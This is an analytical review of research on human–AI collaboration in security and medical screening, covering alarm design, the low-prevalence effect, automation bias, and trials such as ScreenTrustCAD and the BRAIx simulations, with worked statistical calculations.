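A detector that only marks a bag or leaves it unmarked discards information, because a score just above the threshold triggers the same alarm as a very high one. Graded alarms keep some of that information. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared the two kinds of alarm in a simulated subway checkpoint. The yes-or-no version showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain results.

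The results come from 18 graduate students in three groups of six. Each group worked with a different detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each student judged 100 images with each kind of alarm, and 30% of the images contained a prohibited item. Zhou measured performance by d′.

With yes-or-no alarms, the students did better than the detector alone at every level, but their advantage in d′ shrank from about 70% with the worst detector to 11% with the best. With graded alarms, their d′ rose between the 70% and 80% detectors, then fell to 1.87 with the 90% detector. That detector had a d′ of 2.56 by itself, so the students would have done better by following its advice without looking at the images.

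Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable detectors and yes-or-no alarms suit more reliable ones. Only the claim about more reliable detectors has statistical support, because the difference between the two kinds of alarm was significant only with the 90% detector. That result comes from six students, so one or two who misunderstood the messages could have changed it substantially.

Zhou's explanation, that the extra messages confused the students, also has difficulty accounting for the drop. The fall in d′ from its level with yes-or-no alarms to 1.87 means roughly ten more errors per 100 images. But with the 90% detector, only 16 images in 100 had a "Warning" or "Possible safe" message. The students would have had to get most of those wrong, or the messages must also have disrupted their work on the other images.

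Graded alarms may be more useful at an airport, where targets are much rarer than in Zhou's experiment. If 1% of bags contained a target, a yes-or-no alarm from the 90% detector would have a PPV of 8%. With graded alarms, the PPV would be 16% for "Danger" and under 2% for "Warning". An airport could then search every "Danger" bag automatically and let screeners clear "Warning" bags. The automatic searches would catch 80% of the targets and include 4% of the harmless bags. Searching every bag with either message would catch 90% of the targets and include 10% of the harmless bags.

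## Laboratory experiments on rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Many of the calculations so far have kept sensitivity fixed while prevalence changed, which is reasonable for software with a fixed threshold but not for people.

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

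### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 extra mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary breast screening. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, who learned it was a test case only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

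| | Ordinary screening (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during ordinary screening. All six radiologists in the test session found seven of those 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them, so the cancers were visible. The difference in false alarms between screening and the test session was not statistically significant.

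The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses. But a clinic may have more interruptions, which could have increased them. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

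If prevalence explains even part of the gap, sensitivity will be lower in ordinary use than on a test set where defects are common. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a sensitivity of 85.2% for one arrangement, in which an AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist then made the final decision. The paper projects the results to a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer, but leaves sensitivity at 85.2%. If misses rose in the same proportion as they did for Evans and colleagues, sensitivity would be about 63%.

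The projection also implies 208 recalls per 1,000 women, about ten times as many as in the MASAI trial. Radiologists would probably recall far fewer in practice, because they would raise their thresholds when nearly everyone was healthy.

This also affects comparisons between people and AI, because software with a fixed threshold finds the same share of similar cancers at any prevalence. Compared with the AI's, people's sensitivity therefore looks better on a test set with many cancers than it is in the field, and their specificity looks worse.

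### A stricter threshold or a shorter search

Kunar describes the account that Wolfe and Van Wert proposed, in which rarity changes two decisions. People demand more evidence before calling something a target, and they give up searching sooner. (Another proposal was that people press the "absent" key out of habit, but the effect persists when they can correct such slips.)

A stricter threshold should leave d′ unchanged, but a shorter search should lower it because misses increase without a matching drop in false alarms.

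*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, thresholds became stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The average change in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. These results favour the stricter threshold as the main explanation for the effect, although d′ may still fall in some tasks.

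Mammography may be one of them. The error rates that Evans and colleagues reported imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in the clinic. False alarms fell from 27% in the test session to 20% in the clinic. If only the threshold had changed, misses should have risen from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. However, the false-alarm rates come from only 50 healthy cases. If the true false-alarm rate in the clinic was about 10%, which is just inside the confidence interval, a change in threshold alone could explain the difference.

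Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people were told after each image whether they were right, though the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9. Someone who keeps answering "absent" and keeps hearing "correct" soon learns that targets are rare. Inspectors seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the size of the shift in practice.

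In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had medical professionals and novices look for abnormal blood cells without telling them the prevalence. Prevalence had little effect on either group unless it received feedback. But a radiologist in a screening clinic already knows, even without feedback, that cancer is rare, which may be why Evans and colleagues found a large effect there.

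Another reason the average shift of 1.80 is probably too high is that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which often happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the studies did not report enough data for them.

### Probe trials

If people miss rare targets because they expect so few, adding artificial targets might help. Airports already do this with threat image projection, though mainly to train and monitor their staff.

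Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a T among similar-looking Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and showed the students where it was after they answered. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

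The benefit did not extend to other targets. When students had to find either a T or an O, and every probe contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more students improved at finding it.

In one eye-tracking experiment, probes raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked earlier at items that resembled the common probe, but did not inspect significantly more items before giving up. Misses in which their eyes never landed on the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement. Probes had no significant effect on how often students looked at a target without recognising it. So the probes seem to have worked mostly by changing where students looked, a mechanism that the two-part account does not include.

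In the last experiment, probes improved detection of the commonly probed letter even without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common, but they recommend feedback because, without it, a missed probe can't change the searcher's expectations.

At an airport, this would mean that test images of guns make screeners better at finding guns but perhaps not bombs. Becker and colleagues caution that T and O share no features, whereas real weapons might have enough in common for some of the benefit to carry over from one type to another.

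Their task also made false alarms almost impossible, so it could not show whether probes lower the threshold. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, used more ambiguous targets, including blurred discs that imitated tumours. They compared two arrangements with the same workload. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. With the blurred discs, the extra images increased both hits and false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to test the method in a clinical trial, but concluded that they could not recommend it.

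An organisation could make inspectors less strict more easily by asking them to flag anything doubtful. Probes are worth the extra work if they improve d′, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Chen and Howe cite two studies in which bursts of common targets raised d′ among professional baggage screeners and cervical-cancer screeners, and an earlier study in which they did not.

### A simulated second reader

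Prevalence also changes how useful an AI's advice is. Jeremy Wolfe's laboratory has studied this with the Human-AI Collaboration Tester, which lets researchers set the accuracy of a simulated AI. Participants see an array of coloured shapes and decide from the main colour whether the "case" is bad. The AI acts as a second reader, and participants can change their answer when its answer differs from theirs.

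*Project 3 Example*, Mass General Brigham's registration of a later experiment, summarises the earlier results. People did better with the second reader than alone when 50% of cases were bad, but significantly worse when 10% were bad. The registration does not give the size of either difference.

The AI planned for the later experiment has a d′ of 2.2 and a cautious threshold, half a standard deviation stricter than the midpoint between the two bell curves (*c* = 0.5). Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate follow from these numbers:

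*z(sensitivity) = 2.2 / 2 − 0.5 = 0.6, so sensitivity = 72.6%*

*z(false-alarm rate) = −2.2 / 2 − 0.5 = −1.6, so false-alarm rate = 5.5%*

By Bayes' rule, the positive predictive value of the AI's "bad" verdicts is 93% at 50% prevalence and 60% at 10%. But participants hear a "bad" verdict only on cases they have passed, and few of those cases are bad.

Suppose a person flags 80% of the bad cases and 10% of the good ones, and that their errors are independent of the AI's. At 10% prevalence, they pass 830 of every 1,000 cases, of which only 20 are bad. The AI objects to about 15 of those 20 and to 44 of the 810 good ones, so only a quarter of these objections are right:

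| Share of verdicts that are right | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI's "bad" verdicts | 93% | 60% |
| "Bad" when the person said "not bad" | 75% | 25% |
| "Not bad" when the person said "bad" | 30% | 79% |

A person who becomes stricter about what they flag at 10% prevalence leaves more bad cases for the AI to find. If they flag 65% of the bad cases and 4% of the good ones, the share of the AI's objections to passed cases that are correct rises from 25% to about 35%, so most of these objections are still wrong.

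This could explain the earlier results. If the person in the table accepted every objection to a "not bad" answer, they would make about 48 fewer errors per 1,000 cases at 50% prevalence but 30 more at 10%.

At 10% prevalence, the AI is usually right when it objects to a "bad" answer (last row), so a person who accepted only those objections would do better than one working alone. The low PPV therefore explains the harm only if people accepted too many objections to "good" answers. The registration has no data on which objections people accepted.

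In most real inspections, prevalence is much lower than 10%. At 0.5%, the same AI would have a PPV of 6%, and only about 1.5% of its objections to a "not bad" answer would be correct. A useful second reader for rare defects therefore needs a much stricter threshold or a higher d′. The "safety net" in the German PRAIM study used a strict threshold, and at least 9% of the women it flagged had cancer, even though prevalence was below 1%.

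These calculations also assume that people and AI make independent errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, point out one way errors can become shared. People often label the images used to train an AI, and if they miss rare defects, the AI may learn to miss them too. It would then be less likely to flag those defects when an inspector misses them.

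The registered experiment tests prevalences of 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%. The hypotheses are that people will become stricter as bad cases become rarer, and that the second reader will be less effective at low prevalence because of its low PPV. The registry lists the study as completed with 12 participants, but the laboratory does not appear to have published the findings. Each participant judges only 20 bad cases in the second-reader block at 10% prevalence, so the results may be imprecise. Participants also get feedback on every case, which tends to enlarge the low-prevalence effect.

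### Marks that are wrong or missing

Melina Kunar's experiments use marks on mammograms instead of objections. Her participants, mostly students with no medical training, learn to recognise a few cancers that the researchers have digitally inserted into normal mammograms. In the first experiment, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people detected more cancers when a mark was in the right place. When the mark was in the wrong place or absent, they missed many more cancers than people who worked without marks, which is an example of automation bias.

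In a 2022 paper, Kunar tested whether the timing of the marks could reduce the problem. Each student judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The marks were right for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and missing for 20. They also appeared on 225 normal mammograms, so only about a fifth of all marks pointed to a cancer.

In one experiment, students missed 26% of cancers when marks appeared with the image and 32% when they had to ask for them. They asked for marks on only 34% of images. But their false-alarm rate was lower when marks were optional (17% versus 30%).

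In the other experiment, students always saw the marks, either at once or after giving a first answer. They missed 29% of cancers when marks appeared at once and 21% when marks came later, with no significant difference in false alarms. They spent about 1.3 seconds on the first answer and half a second on the second, so they did not search again thoroughly. The delay probably helped because wrong marks could not distract them during their own search.

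But when the mark was right, students missed more cancers if it was delayed (11%) than if it came at once (6%). Kunar suggests that people who have already given an answer are reluctant to change it. She still recommends the delay as the default in clinics, and US regulators already require it.

That is less clearly right for a modern AI, because its marks may be correct much more often than 60% of the time. Judging by Kunar's overall figures, the delay reduced misses by roughly 15 to 28 percentage points on average for cancers with wrong or missing marks, depending on how she averaged the results, and increased them by 5 points for correctly marked cancers. On these numbers, the delay would stop reducing misses overall once an AI correctly marked between 74% and 85% of cancers. This is a rough estimate, since people would probably also trust a better AI more.

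### Messages instead of marks

Some AI systems give a verdict on the whole mammogram instead of marking a place on it. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested four ways of presenting such a verdict, in separate experiments with 152 students in total. The message was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"). It appeared either only on mammograms the AI flagged as suspicious or on all mammograms, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on the rest. The AI was correct for two thirds of the mammograms with cancer and two thirds of those without.

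Students missed the fewest cancers when the AI showed "Cancer Present" only on suspicious mammograms. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four designs. Showing a message on every mammogram led to more misses overall and made students more dependent on the AI. People may search less after an explicit "Cancer Absent" message than after no message.

Patterson and Kunar's recommendation to test the best design in clinics seems reasonable, but there was no group without messages, so even the best design may have been worse than no AI. In the experiment with "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious mammograms, students missed more cancers with the message than without it, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. If chance inflated those misses, it may also account for part of the advantage of the definite wording.

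The reported PPVs should also be read carefully. The best design's average PPV of 67.6% is an average of each student's own PPV, which gives a cautious student with few flags as much weight as one with many. The share of all flags that were right must have been lower. Students flagged 16.7% of mammograms on average, but only 10% of mammograms had a cancer, so at most 60% of their flags could have been right even if they had found every cancer.

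Telling people that an AI makes mistakes may not help much while they are using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged whether samples had more dark or light cells. When a simulated AI was wrong, people who had been warned made errors on 32% of samples, compared with 35% for people who had not. People working without the AI made errors on 4% of the same samples.

### From students to radiologists

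The low-prevalence effect also occurs in experts, though it may be weaker. Lyu and colleagues found a smaller effect among medical professionals than among novices, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they pooled. Results from students are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect among experts, but they predict its size poorly.

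There is also direct evidence that radiologists trust an AI when it flags nothing. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 with cancers that the AI had missed. Their sensitivity on those 14 was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. They also looked around the images slightly less with the AI (0.44 fixations per second against 0.47). This difference seems too small to explain all the extra misses, so radiologists may have seen some of these cancers and dismissed them.

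The study deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes, so it does not show that AI reduces sensitivity overall. If an AI flags 90% of cancers, a 32-point loss in sensitivity on the other 10% lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points on the flagged cancers would offset that loss.

Experience with an AI can also change how often experts reject its advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied hospital radiologists using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of its findings, while others accepted nearly all.

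The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. The rejection rate is consistent with either explanation, and later scans are an imperfect reference standard. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnoses could have been wrong, or treatment could have dissolved real clots.

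## The ScreenTrustCAD trial: who raised the flag

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists discuss any mammogram that a reader flags and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, recorded which readers had flagged each mammogram and what the radiologists decided. The radiologists dismissed most of the AI's flags, but they found cancer in a large share of the women they recalled because of an AI flag. Some commentators concluded that the radiologists trusted the AI too little.

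### Three readers and a panel

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which ran from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, each read every mammogram without access to the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a panel of two radiologists for discussion, not directly to recall. The panel could see the AI's score and marks, and its members were not necessarily the two radiologists who had first read the mammogram.

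Since every mammogram had all three readings, the investigators could work out what any combination of readers would have found by ignoring the flags of the others. These are the results for 55,581 women:

| Readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 | 15.3% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 | 16.8% |
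| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 | 28.6% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 | 15.7% |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI led to 11 more cancers found and 84 fewer needless recalls. The detection rate was 1.04 times the rate with two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The panel had 868 more mammograms to discuss, but the hospital would have saved more than 55,000 readings. Adding the AI as a third reader raised detection by 8%, although a third reader can't lower the number of cancers detected when any reader may flag a mammogram.

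The "AI alone" row may overstate how many cancers a hospital would detect with the AI as its only reader. A radiologist had also flagged 227 of those 246 cancers, and the panel knew it. Without that information, the panel would have to pick out the cancers from 3,162 flags, and it might dismiss some cancers.

None of these figures is a sensitivity. The hospital did further tests only on women the panel recalled, so nobody knew how many cancers all three readers had missed or how many the panel had dismissed.

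### Cancers per recall and per flag

In 2025, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, divided the flags by who had raised them:

| Flagged by | Flags | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per recall | Cancers per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
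| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28% |

This analysis covers 54,991 women, 590 fewer than the first, and includes 34 fewer cancers. The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, five more than the total in the abstract (1,348). This difference is too small to change the overall pattern.

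Per recall, flags raised by the AI alone led to more than six times as many cancers as flags raised by a single radiologist. Per flag, they led to only twice as many, and the difference between 19 and 9 cancers could easily be chance (p is about 0.09). Part of the lead per recall came from in situ cancers, some of which might never have caused harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's, a ratio of about four.

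The 2.5% for two radiologists covers only mammograms that the AI had not flagged. Of all 1,113 mammograms that both radiologists flagged, 146 (13%) led to a cancer diagnosis. The rate was 28% when the AI had also flagged the mammogram and 1.4% when it had not. So the AI's result was very informative even when both radiologists agreed, though the panel's access to the AI's scores may have widened the gap a little.

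### Did radiologists trust the AI too little?

Grimm (2025) answers this question in the title of an editorial, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*. Lunit (2025), which makes the software and helped fund the trial, announced that the results showed a "trust gap". Dembrower and colleagues also suspected that radiologists underestimate AI but, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, acknowledged that the AI may instead have flagged signs less obvious to a radiologist.

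The argument that the panel mistrusted the AI rests on the difference in PPV, which was 22% for the AI's flags and 3.4% for the radiologists'. The panel would produce such a gap if it recalled only the most suspicious of the AI's flags but also recalled doubtful ones from radiologists. However, PPV is an average over everyone recalled, whereas a threshold is the minimum suspicion needed for recall, so the two groups could have very different PPVs even if the panel applied the same threshold to both.

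Suppose the panel recalls every woman whose probability of cancer is at least 2%, whoever flagged her:

| Probability of cancer | AI-only flags | One radiologist's flags | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 8 | Recall |
| 2% | 50 | 255 | Recall |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 1,595 | Dismiss |

The panel would recall 86 women from the first group and 263 from the second, with PPVs of about 22% and 3.5%. These are almost exactly the trial's results, and this imaginary panel produces them without any bias against the AI, because the AI's false alarms are easier to recognise than the radiologists'.

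There is some evidence for this explanation. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study of 10,889 women. Radiologists and other trained readers reviewed 1,345 mammograms that an AI had flagged but that had not led to a recall after ordinary double reading. They recalled 55 women (4.1%), of whom 11 (20%) had cancer, which is very close to the results in Stockholm. The reviewers' reason for more than half of the dismissals was that the mammogram showed no notable change from earlier ones. For another 30%, the reason was that the marked area had benign features, and for 7%, that it was a calcified blood vessel.

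Those are sensible reasons, often based on information the AI lacked, but they don't prove that the dismissals were right. The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the mammograms, which could mean that the false alarms were obvious or that the reviewers expected them to be false. A cry-wolf effect is possible in Stockholm too, since about 99 of every 100 flags raised by the AI alone led to no cancer diagnosis.

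The women whose flags were dismissed can't have had cancer at anything like the 22% rate. That would mean about 400 cancers among 1,800 women, when the whole trial found 269. At the interval cancer rate in the MASAI trial's control group, all 54,991 women together would have had about 97 interval cancers. Even if all 97 had been among the 1,800, the rate in that group would have been 5.4%.

The mammograms that the AI passed provide firmer evidence that the panel used the AI too little. The panel recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, and 18 had cancer. That is 34 needless recalls for each cancer found, compared with 3.5 when only the AI had flagged the woman. All 623 women had further tests, so these figures don't depend on follow-up. If the panel had relied on the AI and recalled none of them, it would have avoided 605 needless recalls and missed 18 cancers. Whether that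 would have been better depends on how bad a missed cancer is, but few of the panel's other decisions had such a low yield.

These recalls also show how little evidence the panel needed to recall a woman. Among women recalled on one radiologist's flag, the average probability of cancer was 3.4%, so some must have had a probability of 3.4% or lower. If the panel judged those risks correctly, it should also have recalled any woman with an AI-only flag and a probability above 3.4%. The dispute about trust therefore depends on whether many of the 1,800 dismissed women had a risk above about 3%.

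### Following up the dismissed women

To find out, investigators would need to count the cancers that later appeared among the 1,800 women and compare them with those among the 1,595 whom the panel dismissed after one radiologist's flag. They should also check whether each cancer appeared where the AI had put its mark. If more than about 61 of the 1,800 had a cancer that further tests would have found, recalling them would have found cancer more often than recalling women on one radiologist's flag did. This would be strong evidence of a double standard. A lower total could still hide a high-risk group, so they should also break the results down by AI score.

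Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up, which would have ended in May 2024 for the last women screened. They do not appear to have published the follow-up results by December 2026. GEMINI's results also came out before its three-year follow-up was available.

The closest substitute is an English study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), which used old mammograms from 45,602 women whose later health was already known. The study replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI's and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the cases that needed *arbitration*, the English equivalent of the Stockholm discussion. The pairs overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with it, so 3.9% of the women they dismissed had a cancer that was found within 39 months.

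This is slightly above the 3.4%, which seems to support the charge of mistrust. But 52 of the 93 cancers were found only at the next screening round, about three years later, and some might have been too small for further tests to find at the time. The AI had also marked entirely the wrong place for 36 of the 84 cancers with a known location. If a flag counts as correct only when a mark is on a cancer, the rate among dismissed women falls to about 2.2%. That is close to the yield of the least productive recalls in Stockholm, so the English results leave the question open.

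Follow-up could show that a panel dismissed too many AI flags, but not that it did so out of mistrust. Researchers could test for mistrust by showing panels the same marked mammograms and telling them, at random, that an AI or a colleague had raised the flag. If panels recalled fewer women when they thought the flag came from an AI, the difference could not be due to the images.

### How much of the AI's advantage survives

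When a panel has the last word, a cancer has to pass two filters, as a flaw does when analysts read only the reactor data that an AI has flagged. Warren and colleagues measured both the share of cancers flagged and the share of those that the pairs then recalled. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Cancers | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
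|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The person and the AI together flagged 70 more cancers than the two people did, but after arbitration they were only 9 ahead. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An evaluation that stopped at the flags would have reported 65.4% and 55.7%. (The two people flagged all 352 cancers in the first row by definition, since their flags were how the programme found them.)

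In the arrangement with the AI, arbitration cut the false-alarm rate among women without cancer from 11.8% to 3.2%, as intended. But it also removed most of the early detections, because the pairs recalled only 12 (27%) of the 44 interval cancers that reached them with the AI's help. If a better AI flagged all 136 interval cancers and the pairs still recalled 27%, the programme would find 37, fewer than the 44 that the current AI and first reader already flag.

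Warren and colleagues examined why the readers had overruled the AI on the 93 cancers. Three quarters of those women had earlier mammograms for comparison, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI does not analyse earlier images, so readers may have dismissed a cancer because the area had hardly changed. The AI had also put an average of 1.27 false marks on each of these cases, compared with 0.52 on all cases with cancer, and the extra marks may have made its advice look unreliable. Fixing these problems requires changes to the software. Telling readers to trust the AI more would not fix them and would bring back some of the 2,307 false alarms.

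### Five places for an AI

A screening programme can also decide how much power people have to overrule the AI. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) simulated five ways of using the AI reader from BRAIx, an Australian research project. The simulations used 149,105 past screening examinations from the state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements.

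| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 79.8% | 96.0% | 308,091 |
| AI alone makes every decision | 75.0% | 96.0% | 0 |
| One radiologist decides, with the AI's advice | 67.3% | 95.6% | 149,105 |
| AI replaces the second radiologist | 82.3% | 96.3% | 160,132 |
| AI recalls the highest scores and clears the lowest; radiologists read the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | 59,453 |
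| One radiologist reads low scores; the usual team reads high ones | 77.2% | 95.7% | 166,292 |

These figures assume the AI does not affect radiologists' decisions, so the single radiologist's 67.3% is roughly what an average radiologist achieves without help.

Replacing the second radiologist with AI gives the highest sensitivity, 82.3%, but this result depends on a simulated third reader. Frazer and colleagues based the simulation on past third readings, in which radiologists settled disagreements between two colleagues and correctly recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer. The English readers were much less willing to recall the additional cancers that an AI flagged, so 82.3% is probably too high. The simulated gain over current practice is only 33 cancers, and it would disappear if third readers dismissed 33 more cancers than they did in the simulation. Letting the AI directly recall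 the women with the highest scores avoids this risk for them, because no radiologist can overrule it, but it also means that nobody can catch the false alarms among them before recall.

Frazer and colleagues then modelled automation bias. Whenever a radiologist disagreed with the AI, the simulation switched the radiologist's answer to the AI's in a fixed share of cases, *q*. This gives

*sensitivity with bias = (1 − q) × radiologist's sensitivity + q × AI's sensitivity*

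For a single radiologist, a *q* of 50% raises sensitivity from about 67% to 71%, because the AI is better than the average radiologist. In this model, automation bias is harmful only when the AI is worse than the person it influences. The AI is worse than third readers, who see the difficult cases and have more information. Even so, third readers would have to switch to the AI's answer in about 30% of their disagreements with it before replacing the second reader became worse than current practice.

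The simulation also included radiologists who switched only when the AI was right, and others who switched only when it was wrong. When they switched in half of such disagreements, the sensitivity of the triage arrangement in the last row of the table ranged from about 73% to 83%. This arrangement would match current practice if radiologists corrected 15% of the errors on which the AI disagreed with them. A benefit of this kind is plausible, because triage in MASAI detected more cancers than ordinary double reading.

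The model's main weakness is its assumption that radiologists are as likely to give in when the AI flags something they would pass as when it passes something they would flag. Real radiologists seem to treat the two cases very differently. In the experiment with 14 cancers that an AI had missed, radiologists' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they had the AI's advice, which corresponds to a *q* of about 45%. In Stockholm, the panel recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, so *q* for those flags was at most 4.6%.

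Using both rates in the model changes the result for a single radiologist. The simulations imply that about 15% of all cancers are caught by the AI but missed by the radiologist, and that the reverse is true of about 9%. A radiologist who accepted 4.6% of the AI's corrections and 45% of its mistaken all-clears would gain less than one percentage point of sensitivity and lose about four. Sensitivity would fall from 67% to about 64%, although the AI finds 75% of cancers by itself. The 64% is only an illustration because the two rates come from different settings, but it shows that a good AI can make a radiologist worse if the radiologist accepts its mistaken all-clears more often than its corrections.

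## Chest X-rays: how radiologists weigh an AI's estimate

Most of the studies so far recorded whether people flagged an item, which shows when an AI changed their verdict but not how much it changed their opinion. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked radiologists for probabilities instead. They could then compare the answers given with and without an AI's estimate to work out how much weight radiologists gave it.

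### An accurate AI that did not help

The study had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. Alongside each X-ray, they saw the AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, is a 2019 neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions and doesn't use the history.

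Some of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 68 judged the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its estimate changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the opinion of five chest specialists, who saw the X-ray and the patient's history. A condition counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. A participant's error was the distance between their probability and the right answer, so someone who gave 30% for an absent condition was wrong by 30 points. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

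The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's and they took about 4% longer. But their average error, about 22 points, did not change significantly. Seeing the patient's history reduced their error by 4%, or slightly less than one point.

The benefit of the history may be partly an artefact. The specialists had read the same notes, so participants who also read them would tend to agree with the specialists even where the notes were misleading. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other versions of the reference standard, but all of those versions rely on radiologists' opinions.

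The average also hides two opposite effects of the AI. Radiologists became more accurate when it gave a condition a probability below 20%, and less accurate when it gave a middling one. Using extra information correctly can't make someone less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have used the AI's estimates incorrectly.

### Updating on overlapping evidence

Suppose 2% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 49. A radiologist's reading of the X-ray multiplies the odds by 5, and the AI's result multiplies them by 10. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 50 to 49, or a probability of about 50%.

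But the radiologist and the AI looked at the same X-ray, and the AI may be responding to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. The right multiplier is the AI's likelihood ratio among X-rays that look equally suspicious to the radiologist. If that ratio is 3, the odds are 15 to 49, or about 23%. A radiologist who uses the full 10 counts some of the evidence twice and gets more than double the correct probability.

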